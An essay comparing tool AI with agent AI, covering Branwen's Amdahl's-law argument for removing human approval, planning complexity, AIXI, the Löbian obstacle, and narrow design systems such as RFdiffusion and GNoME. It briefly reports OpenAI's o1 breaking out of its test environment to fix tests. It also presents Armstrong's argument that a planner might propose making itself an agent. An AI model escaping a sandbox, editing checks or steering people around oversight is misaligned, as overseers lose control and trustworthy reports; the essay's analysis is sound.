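In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen uses Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process becomes when one part of it speeds up, to explain why one would expect AI systems to consult people less as they improve. Suppose a decision takes 100 seconds, 50 for the program and 50 for the person who approves it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If the program becomes ten times faster, a decision takes 55 seconds, and removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast. The better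 the program gets, the more its owner loses by waiting for approval, and eventually a less accurate program that acts alone may be worth more than an accurate one that waits. Tallinn had foreseen the same pressure on rival groups, each anxious to keep its planner from sitting idle until someone read the output.

Branwen's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to their engines and chose among the suggested moves. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings. Chess is a favourable case because the result of a game is always clear and a lost game harms nobody. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the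 change in other fields, but thinks the pressure for it would remain.

None of this makes agents easier to build, but it gives people a reason to accept the extra difficulty. Branwen's second argument, about ability, is that a system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and how to adjust its own training should learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it.

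A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to locate the point between 0 and 1 at which the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". With *n* examples at random positions, the remaining uncertainty is roughly 1/*n*, so finding the point to within one part in a million takes about a million examples. A learner that picks its own examples can ask about the middle of the remaining interval each time, which halves it, so 20 answers are enough. Choice matters even more when success is rare. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably not include a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection would have no successes to learn from. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in records of human games, and it became superhuman only after it had played against itself and reached positions that no human game contained.

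Branwen adds what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except report, so its possible behaviours *A* include all those of a tool, *T*. If *V* measures how good a behaviour is, then

max over *A* of *V* ≥ max over *T* of *V*

and the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. That is correct, but it compares the best possible systems, and a developer gets only what training manages to find. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to implement and may need much more computing power to train, and describes reinforcement learning as "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". On the question of difficulty, then, this essay partly supports the other side.

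Branwen also uses the word "agent" too broadly. Many of the examples are choices that a network makes while it computes an answer, or that a program makes during training. A translation system may choose which words to concentrate on, but it is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Drexler's account of automated AI research already includes programs that search for network designs and training settings. A system can also become more of an agent without becoming less narrow. YouTube used to recommend videos with a program that predicted what a person would watch next. It switched to one that learned from the effects of its recommendations, which the lead author of that work called the site's largest launch improvement in two years. Branwen's case for independence is strong, but it offers little evidence on whether general systems are easy to build.

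### A planner that recommends itself

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued that a good enough planner might propose turning itself into an agent. A user asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources at hand, such as money, energy and influence. The planner is one of those resources and may be the most powerful, so for almost any goal, the best plan could be to make the planner an agent with that goal. The user might not recognise such a plan, because it could be a complicated scheme that has this result as a side effect, or an arrangement under which people consult the planner constantly and always take its advice.

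Armstrong's problem can arise in Karnofsky's scheme only if the list of possible actions includes ways of using the program, and if the program can predict what it would do once released. A route planner meets neither condition, since its list contains only routes. A planner for every domain would probably meet both, so the problem appears at about the point where the planner becomes general.

One commenter saw no problem to solve, because Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. A better objection in the same discussion was that a tool ordered to complete a limited task and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that an order to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. A person would still have to accept the plan, however. Armstrong regarded the argument as proved only for a toy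 example and thought it would take much longer to find out how far it applied to real systems.

Developers have already attached harnesses to language models and sold the result as coding agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies build agents because their users want them. It adds that AIs become more like agents as companies train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends this. As an example, it cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

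In 2012, Karnofsky suspected that the difference between tools and agents might be a good reason for AI experts to be unconcerned about these risks. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had changed his view after getting to know the field better. The change concerned how seriously to take the risk and did not require him to conclude that general self-improvers were easy to build.

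### Where the two views part

Once the arguments about safety and about the Singularity Institute are set aside, five disagreements remain.

1. Whether general planning is harder in kind than planning in one domain. Karnofsky thought that a program could learn by trial and error only where people could simulate the domain. Yudkowsky thinks that a system trained hard enough on some tasks acquires the patterns that serve for the rest.

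2. Whether specialised systems give people enough. Keep The Future Human, a recent proposal to stop short of general AI, maintains that tool AI can provide almost everything people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Branwen quotes, that there are too many tasks for special-purpose software to cover, and that some of them would have changed before the programmers had finished. Drexler's answer is a service that builds new services, which moves the dispute to whether that service is still narrow.

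3. Whether a system can judge changes to itself. Tallinn's second scenario assumes a system that can predict their effects better than its developers. Karnofsky doubted that anyone, human or machine, would have a usable score for general intelligence.

4. Whether gains compound. Suppose that the first round of self-improvement adds an amount *g* to a system's ability and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total gain levels off at *g*/(1 − *r*), which for *r* = 0.5 is only twice the first gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no ceiling. Tallinn's examples make it plausible that *g* is above zero and give no hint of the size of *r*.

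5. Whether hardware sets a limit. Tallinn's scenarios mention code and hardware in the same breath, and neither he nor Karnofsky discussed how long it takes to make a chip. Amdahl's law applies here as well. If half the time between one generation of AI and the next goes on building and installing chips, then even instant progress in software can only double the pace.

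## What theory says about general planning and self-modification

Mathematics can help with two of these disagreements: whether general planning differs in kind from planning in one domain, and whether a system can judge changes to itself. Most of the relevant theorems are about systems with unlimited time, data or memory, so applying them to systems that people could build takes some care.

### Finding a plan

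A planner searches a graph in which each node is a possible state of the world and each edge is an action that turns one state into another. A plan is a path from the present state to one that meets the goal. The graph for a road map is small, since even a continent has only tens of millions of junctions, but most planning problems have graphs too large to write out. If *n* facts can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ states, so 100 facts give about 10³⁰ states.

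In 1971, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute introduced STRIPS, a simple language for stating planning problems. A STRIPS problem consists of conditions that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of operators. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The operator that moves C from A to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table, A is clear, and C is no longer on A. Describing a three-block problem this way takes 12 conditions and 18 operators.

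*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Complexity theorists generally assume that no such method exists.

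The first of the proof's two parts shows that planning needs little memory. With *n* conditions, the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a longer one would pass through some state twice. To find out whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state and check whether each half can be done in at most *N*/2 steps. It repeats this until the halves are single steps. The program only has to remember a few states for each halving, and *n* halvings are enough. For 100 conditions, this takes very little memory, but the program might run for longer than the age of the universe.

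The second half shows that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. Bylander showed how to encode any computer with limited memory as a planning problem. The conditions record the symbol in each memory cell, which cell the machine is reading and the machine's internal state. Three operators reproduce each step of the machine, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A planner that could quickly solve every STRIPS problem could therefore quickly solve every problem that such machines can solve.

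Simplifying the operators helps little. The problem remains PSPACE-complete when each operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions. With one of each, its exact complexity is unknown. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) needed about two weeks of computing to prove, in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, that with six conditions no shortest plan of this kind has more than 39 actions. But planning becomes easy if every operator changes a single condition and requires only that certain conditions be true. A slightly modified version of the blocks problem belongs to this class, since a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan for blocks is still hard.

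Bylander's results hold for any planner because they describe sets of problems, not methods of solving them. A narrow planner avoids the worst case only if the problems in its domain form an easier set. A general planner that recognised those problems could run the same algorithm on them. The results therefore don't make general planning harder than narrow planning on any given problem, but a general planner has the extra task of working out what kind of problem it has.

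Bylander noticed that his three easy classes seemed to need quite different algorithms, and he guessed that the study of general-purpose planning would become the study of many special-purpose problems. By 2011, planning programs worked well in many domains despite his theorem. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Bylander attributed this to domain-dependent analysis and algorithms. This supports the narrow-first view to the extent that someone has to do the analysis, but the theorem doesn't imply that a person must do it. Nor does it rule out a general planner that usually finds a decent plan and sometimes gives up, which is as well as people do.

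### The Rubik's cube

The Rubik's cube is a planning problem with a perfect world model and a clear goal, and it has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions. Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues proved in *God's Number is 20* (2010) that every position is at most 20 moves from the solved cube, counting any turn of one face as one move.

The first lower bound came from counting. There are about 2 × 10¹⁹ effectively different sequences of 17 moves or fewer, which is less than half the number of positions, so some positions must need at least 18. In 1995 Michael Reid proved that one particular position needs 20 moves. Mathematicians and programmers lowered the upper bound from 52 moves in 1981 to 29 in 1995 and 22 in 2008.

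To close the gap, Rokicki's group divided the positions into 2,217,093,120 sets, each small enough to fit in a PC's memory. Turning a scrambled cube upside down or reflecting it in a mirror does not change the number of moves it needs. With this symmetry and an argument about how the sets cover one another, the group had to solve only 55,882,296 sets. Its program looked for a solution of 20 moves or fewer for each position and did not check whether a shorter one existed. A desktop computer could process a billion positions a second when it took a whole set at once, compared with 3,900 when it took random positions one by one. The full computation used about 35 years of processor time, which Google's computers supplied in a few weeks.

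The same desktop computer could find a provably shortest solution to a single random position in about three seconds. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* was therefore wrong to claim that nobody can work out the minimum number of moves between two positions. However, nobody had a shortest solution for every position. At the rates the group reported, finding them all would take roughly 17,000 years of processor time, which is a lot of computation but not impossible.

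Rubik's Cube solvers find shortest solutions with a search related to A\*, taking the estimate *h* from a precomputed table. One such table lists how many moves it takes to solve each of the 88,179,840 arrangements of the corner pieces alone. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving its corners, so this estimate is never too high.

Each side can use this example. Once people understood the cube, they could write a program without general intelligence that solves it far better than any person. But reaching that understanding took 30 years, and very little of it would help with a sliding-tile puzzle. Yudkowsky's main point therefore still holds despite his mistake, because a planner for every puzzle would have to discover such structure itself. We can't infer how hard that ability is to build from either the cube or Bylander's theorem.

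### A general agent in one line

If computing power were free, a general planner would be easy to specify. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did so in 2000 with an agent called AIXI, which receives an observation *o* and a reward *r* after each action *a*. It has a lifetime of *m* cycles. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the rule for its action in cycle *k* in a single line:

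*a*ₖ = argmax over *a*ₖ of ∑ over *o*ₖ*r*ₖ of … max over *a*ₘ of ∑ over *o*ₘ*r*ₘ of [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] · ∑ over *q* of 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- *q* is a program that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each *q* is one possible world model, and the sum includes every such program that a universal computer could run.
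- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is its weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations count for most.
- *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each ∑ over *o* and *r* adds up the results over everything the environment might return, and each max picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent will see each result before it has to choose again.
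- The argmax at the front gives the action to take now. Once the real observation and reward arrive, every program that predicted something else drops out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns.

AIXI's specification is short, but no computer can carry it out. AIXI is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at the right action that eventually settles down, but cannot tell when it has done so. The short specification has nonetheless led to a claim in online debates that the best general agent fits in a few hundred lines of C and that narrow abilities such as vision and humour are the hard part.

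Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore described a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per cycle. It first searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate the reward they will earn. In each cycle, it runs the programs with such proofs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest reward estimate. Hutter showed that, in a sense he defined, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits.

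Each cycle takes about *t* · 2ˡ steps, and the search for proofs adds an enormous start-up time. If *l* is 100 bits, roughly the information in 12 characters of text, and each program runs for only a nanosecond, one cycle would take about 40 trillion years. Hutter thought a direct implementation was possible for toy environments at best. He believed that intelligence has a simple theory, but he agreed that practical systems should have special-purpose algorithms from the start.

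A much rougher approximation, called MC-AIXI-CTW, does run. By 2011 it had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. Mistakes do no harm in these small worlds, but Hutter pointed out that a robot that started with no built-in skills would probably run out of battery before it learned to recharge.

AIXI is good evidence that generality doesn't require a long or complicated definition, which counts against a difference in kind between general and narrow systems. It is very weak evidence that a general agent is easy to build, because the few hundred lines don't account for the computing power needed, which is almost all of the difficulty.

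### What a general predictor has to contain

A practical predictor has to be computable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that a computable predictor cannot be both simple and very general.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the first bits of an endless sequence and guesses the next one. It learns to predict the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity *K* of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

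1. Take any predictor *p*. Write a program that runs *p*, outputs the opposite of its guess, runs *p* again on the result, and continues in this way. The predictor is wrong about every bit of this sequence.
2. The program consists of *p* and a few extra instructions, so the complexity of the sequence is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a small constant.
3. Suppose now that *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. The sequence from step 1 must then have a complexity above *n*, so *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

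A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself contain about a million bits, even with unlimited time and data.

Legg also proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once *n* is large enough. This makes the theorem less forbidding, because a complex predictor is needed only for sequences that take a practically impossible amount of computation to produce. It seems unlikely that an agent would need to predict any of those. But the short predictor is too slow to use, since after 100 bits it would have to try about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Legg observed that the argument in step 1 also applies to running time, so a predictor that takes little time for each guess will fail on some sequence that takes little time to produce.

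Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors would eventually have to become mainly experimental. That fits what happened later, though it doesn't mean people have to write all the complexity themselves. A large language model contains billions of numbers, which a fairly short training program derives from text. The theorem applies to the finished model, not to the work its developers did.

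### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are often cited in favour of specialised systems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns programs that look for a high score by testing candidates one at a time, without testing any candidate twice. If there are finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores, all such programs do equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

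For example, if three candidates each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. Whichever candidate a program tests first, that candidate scores 1 in four of them. If the program finds a 1, those four assignments remain, and each untested candidate scores 1 in exactly two of them. The first result gives no information about the other candidates, so no choice of what to test next is better than any other.

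This depends on giving equal weight to all assignments, and nearly all of them are noise. With 1,000 candidates, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign scores of 0 or 1, and fewer than one in a thousand of these lists of scores can be compressed by more than ten bits. Real problems usually have far more structure. Similar wings, for example, have similar lift, and the same physics applies to all of them. The theorems do not refute AIXI, because it favours short programs and so does not weight all worlds equally.

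The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to specialists. Averaged over all possible ways of scoring outcomes, a chess engine's search is no better than picking moves at random. Its advantage comes from information about chess. A general agent needs information too, but a preference for simple explanations may be enough to make it useful in many domains. The theorems can't establish how much a specialist gains by assuming more, because that depends on the domain.

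### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a result about agents instead of predictors. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action *a* in a state *s* leads to a next state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent's chance of reaching any goal of depth up to *n* only has to be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

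They prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent has to pull the lever 100 times, and its first action must be a bet on whether the door will open more than *k* times. If *k* is 10, a competent agent bets that it will, and if *k* is 50, it bets that it won't. It changes its bet when *k* is about 30, which shows that the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every action and state gives a full model of the environment, so the agent's behaviour must already contain that model in some form.

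For a perfect agent and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. For a rare event with *P* = 0.01, the bound at a depth of 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very good at reaching goals and still have almost no information about rare events, some of which may be disasters. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model.

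Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

They conclude that training an agent to do a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. If nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent has to learn by acting, which can go only as fast as real events happen. This is a formal version of the argument about wings and simulators, and probably the best theoretical support for the narrow-first view.

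The theorem also supports the opposing view, because a small set of simple goals is enough to force an agent to learn a model that contains what it would need, in principle, to reach any other goal in the same environment. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars. An agent therefore needs little extra knowledge to pursue a new goal, unless the environment is also new. A new goal may still take a lot of computing time, since the agent has to search for a plan even with a perfect model.

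The original proof covered only agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. An agent that sometimes chooses at random must still learn its environment, but the model an observer can extract from its choices is less accurate. Neither result implies that the agent uses its model to plan, or that the model is complete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. How much detail a useful general agent needs in its model is an open question, and the difficulty of building the agent depends heavily on the answer.

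### Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

The agents in all these theorems have fixed programs, and AIXI cannot even properly represent a change to itself. Hutter defined the agent and the environment as two separate machines that exchange only actions and perceptions, so the computer that runs the agent is not part of the world the agent models. Yudkowsky remarked that AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own head. AIXI could learn from experience that some actions lead to low rewards. But it considers only computable programs and is not itself computable, so none of those programs contains AIXI, and it cannot predict how damage or an upgrade would change its own choices.

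In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that does include itself in its model. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world. A second program, the proof searcher, runs alongside it.
2. It stores a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the reward it should maximise.
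3. The proof searcher derives theorems from these axioms, one after another.
4. It looks for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now would lead to a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
5. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

In step 4, the value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not accept a small gain now if it can expect more by waiting. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite it makes is optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are true.

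A machine that must prove a change is beneficial before making it is limited by its axioms. It might well prove that a new sorting routine returns the same results as the old one in fewer steps, but to prove that a new way of reading medical scans will earn more reward, it would need true axioms about patients, scanners and diseases. It would therefore reject, or never consider, most of the changes that a human engineer would make based on good evidence.

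Legg showed that for large enough *n*, no consistent formal system can prove of any predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, although such predictors exist. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor that had such a proof. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts Legg's theorem that the predictor must be complex. Legg estimated that this limit sets in when *n* is around 1,000, which is not very large. A Gödel machine might get around it by proving that a new version is better than the old one without proving how good either is.

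### The Löbian obstacle

Another problem arises if the new version will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal theory *T*, that the action is safe. It is trying to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*.

Let *φ* be the statement that some action is safe, and let □*φ* mean that *T* proves *φ*. The agent knows that its successor will take the action only if □*φ*. To approve the successor, it has to infer "the action is safe" from "*T* proves that the action is safe". It cannot check each action in advance, because it does not know what a cleverer successor will think of. So it needs to prove □*φ* → *φ* in general, which amounts to proving that *T* can be trusted.

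The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent theory that can express ordinary arithmetic. His theorem is that if *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* proves *φ*. To derive it, assume *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. A standard technique for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence *ψ* that *T* proves equivalent to □*ψ* → *φ*. *T* then proves each of the following.

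1. □*ψ* → □(□*ψ* → *φ*), because *ψ* is equivalent to □*ψ* → *φ*.
2. □*ψ* → (□□*ψ* → □*φ*), because *T* can combine proofs.
3. □*ψ* → □□*ψ*, because *T* can verify its own proofs.
4. □*ψ* → □*φ*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □*ψ* → *φ*, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. *ψ*, because line 5 is equivalent to it.
7. □*ψ*, because *T* has just proved *ψ*.
8. *φ*, from lines 5 and 7.

The derivation works for any *φ*, so if *T* proved □*φ* → *φ* for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. An agent can avoid this by approving only successors that use a weaker theory than its own. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, and a long series of rewrites would use up the agent's ability to reason. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several partial solutions, each with drawbacks.

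Despite this obstacle, an agent can use proofs to justify some self-modifications. It can replace a routine with one that it has proved equivalent, or approve a successor whose possible actions it can check one by one. But it cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, and a long process of self-improvement seems to require such approval.

An agent that tests its changes avoids this problem. It runs the old and new versions on a sample of tasks and keeps the one with the higher score, as present-day programs that rewrite themselves do. The agent only needs to know how often its successor succeeds, so it never has to conclude that something is true because its successor has proved it.

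The agent gives up assurance about the cases it hasn't tested. If a new version passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. That still allows for up to about 3,000 failures in a million actions, and it gives no guarantee about cases of a different kind. The risks also add up over many rewrites, just as small error rates do over the steps of a long task.

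The Löbian obstacle therefore makes the results of self-modification hard to guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a system from modifying itself successfully. A laboratory that is satisfied with test results can ignore the obstacle, but it still needs a good test. For general ability, designing that test again raises Karnofsky's question of how a program could determine which changes are improvements.

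## What specialised systems have designed

In many single domains, people can specify exactly which changes are improvements. If the narrow-first view is right, programs should be able to find useful designs in those domains without general intelligence. They have done so for more than 20 years, although the designs also took a good deal of human work.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. The mission's managers had hired a contractor to design the antennas by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, a team that included NASA engineers, used a computer to evolve a competing design. The mission required an antenna that weighed less than 165 g, fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, and gave a strong enough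 signal in every direction between 40° and 80° from its axis.

The engineers decided that the antenna would be a bent wire with four identical arms. They encoded each candidate arm as a set of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle", so that a changed instruction produced a changed shape. A simulator calculated the signal from the complete antenna, and the score combined three penalties:

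*F* = *v* × *e* × *o*

Here *v* rises with the power that bounces back towards the transmitter, *e* measures how far the signal is from its target strength, and *o* reflects the number of directions in which the signal is below the permitted minimum. The algorithm kept the antennas with the lowest *F*, varied them and repeated the process. Linden and colleagues say this kind of search covers millions of candidates, and SpaceNews reported that the first design took about 10 hours of computing.

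While the first antenna was going through its flight tests, the mission moved to a lower orbit, and the antenna also had to transmit along its axis. More computing would not have helped, because every candidate in the search had four symmetrical arms, which send no signal in that direction. The engineers switched to a single arm, ruled out branching wires because they had been hard to make precisely enough, and rewrote part of the formula for scoring candidates. They had a new antenna in less than a month.

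The evolved antenna met the requirements in a NASA test chamber and flew in March 2006, becoming the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, while a pair of the contractor's antennas was 38% efficient. Design and construction took about three person-months instead of five, so people still did months of work, although the search itself ran for hours. NASA planned only three months of measurements, and in 2026 the antenna matters mainly as a precedent.

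### Proteins

Biologists put well over 100,000 measured protein structures into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. From 1994 they also ran a regular competition to predict held-out structures. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratories can measure them.

Protein designers instead want a new protein that does a particular job. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, turned a predictor into a design tool. They took structures from the Protein Data Bank, displaced their parts at random in up to 200 steps, and trained a network to recover the originals. RFdiffusion starts from noise and gradually removes it until a plausible protein backbone appears. A user can constrain the result in advance, for example by specifying the patch of a virus that the new protein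 should bind to.

The network had already learned to predict structures before this training began. It did far worse when the team trained it for the same length of time without that preparation. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars, but within a single science.

RFdiffusion designs only the backbone. A second network, ProteinMPNN, typically proposes eight amino acid sequences for each backbone, and AlphaFold2 then evaluates them. A design passes if AlphaFold2 confidently predicts that the sequence will fold to within 2 ångströms of the intended shape, roughly the width of an atom. RFdiffusion can generate a backbone of 100 amino acids in 11 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about eight and a half minutes for an earlier method.

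Watson and colleagues made and tested many of the designs. At least eight of 11 proteins with a particular barrel shape dissolved in water, withstood heat and had spectra that matched the design. An electron microscope showed one designed protein attached to an influenza protein almost exactly as intended.

Binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, are the most useful product so far. *Protein engineering*, a status report on the field, lists choosing the site on the target as the first step, which people often do by hand. The search that follows can be large. One project, described in *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors*, targeted a protein found on the cells of a blood cancer. It generated 20,000 to 30,000 structures with RFdiffusion and another 1,000 to 2,000 designs with a program called BindCraft. *Design Trade-Offs between Target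 Binding and Self-Association* reports that laboratory success rates before deep learning were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets.

By spring 2026, researchers had used RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and Rosetta, an older physics-based program, to design binders for more than 200 target proteins and confirmed them by experiment. For many targets, the main question is now what to bind and why. The approved COVID-19 vaccine SKYCovione already contains a computer-designed protein particle, but the particle's designers used Rosetta.

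AlphaFold2 is an imperfect check because it is a learned model. A search for designs that it rates highly will also find some that it overrates, just as a search in an imperfect wing model favours wings whose performance the model greatly overestimates. BindCraft is especially prone to this because it adjusts each sequence to raise AlphaFold2's rating. Laboratories therefore still have to make the proteins, although far fewer than before.

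The check is probably less dependable for newer kinds of design. In December 2025, the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle made RFdiffusion3 freely available. It models every atom and can design proteins around DNA and small molecules. Tamarind Bio's *Use RFdiffusion3 Online* reports that 6–9% of the model's DNA-binding designs passed the computer check, and that one of the five designs researchers tested bound DNA. With only five tests, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 70%.

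### Crystals by the hundred thousand

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a much larger search by Google DeepMind for inorganic crystals that would not break down into other compounds. A crystal counts as stable if its energy per atom is no higher than that of any mixture of other known crystals with the same overall composition. For example, if A₂B has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom and AB₂ has −1.2, an equal mixture of the two has the same composition as AB and averages −1.1. A crystal of AB must then be at −1.1 or below to count as stable.

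Physicists had already developed the evaluator, density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way to calculate a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. There were more than a billion candidates, too many to check with DFT, so researchers first estimated their energies with neural networks and used DFT to check only the promising ones. The DFT results then became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of checked structures that were stable according to DFT rose from less than 6% to more than 80%, compared with about 1% in earlier work.

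GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals, and 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of these, or about 0.2%. The share is small mainly because nobody has tried to make most of them. A more accurate calculation also found that 84% of the crystals with two or three elements were stable.

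In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds on the list that were at once credible, new and useful. Their main complaint was that the predictions didn't account for temperature. In many of the predicted crystals, very similar metals, such as terbium and samarium, occupy separate places in a regular pattern. Such a pattern can have the lowest energy at absolute zero, the temperature DFT calculations assume, but at the temperatures at which chemists make crystals, these atoms would almost certainly mix at random.

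The effect is easy to estimate. At a temperature *T*, the most stable arrangement of atoms is the one with the lowest *E* − *TS*, where *E* is the energy and *S*, the entropy, grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. Mixing two metals in equal parts lowers this quantity by *kT* ln 2 per shared site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, or about 60 thousandths of an electronvolt at 1,000 kelvin. In TbSmSeO₂, one of the compounds that Cheetham and Seshadri criticise, two atoms in five are on such sites, so mixing lowers it by about 24 thousandths per atom. GNoME's networks predicted DFT energies to within 11 thousandths per atom on average. For such a compound, the evaluator's omission of the entropy of mixing was therefore a larger problem than the networks' prediction error.

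A pattern that would not exist in reality can also make a known structure look new. Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structural types. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from the full database and found a known counterpart for every one, although with such a small sample, up to about a quarter of the database could still lack one. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted more than 41,000 entries, about 11%, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium, most of which have little prospect of use. They argued that a compound becomes a material only when somebody shows that it is useful, which nobody had done for any of these.

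They still found the overall compositions credible and thought that adding some knowledge of chemistry would filter out many of the trivial ones. The best evidence for GNoME is that it predicted many materials that other people also found. The Materials Project, another large database, added 3,182 compositions after GNoME's starting data were collected. GNoME had 2,202 of them, and 91% of these had the same structure in both databases.

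Attempts to make the crystals have not settled the dispute. According to *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley tried to make 58 GNoME crystals and reported making 43, seven of them only partially. A program that compares crystal shapes took seconds to find close matches for all 43 in a database of known crystals. In 2026, Smit and Garcia still argued in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that predictions will become real materials only if AI is combined with deep chemical insight.

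### AlphaEvolve

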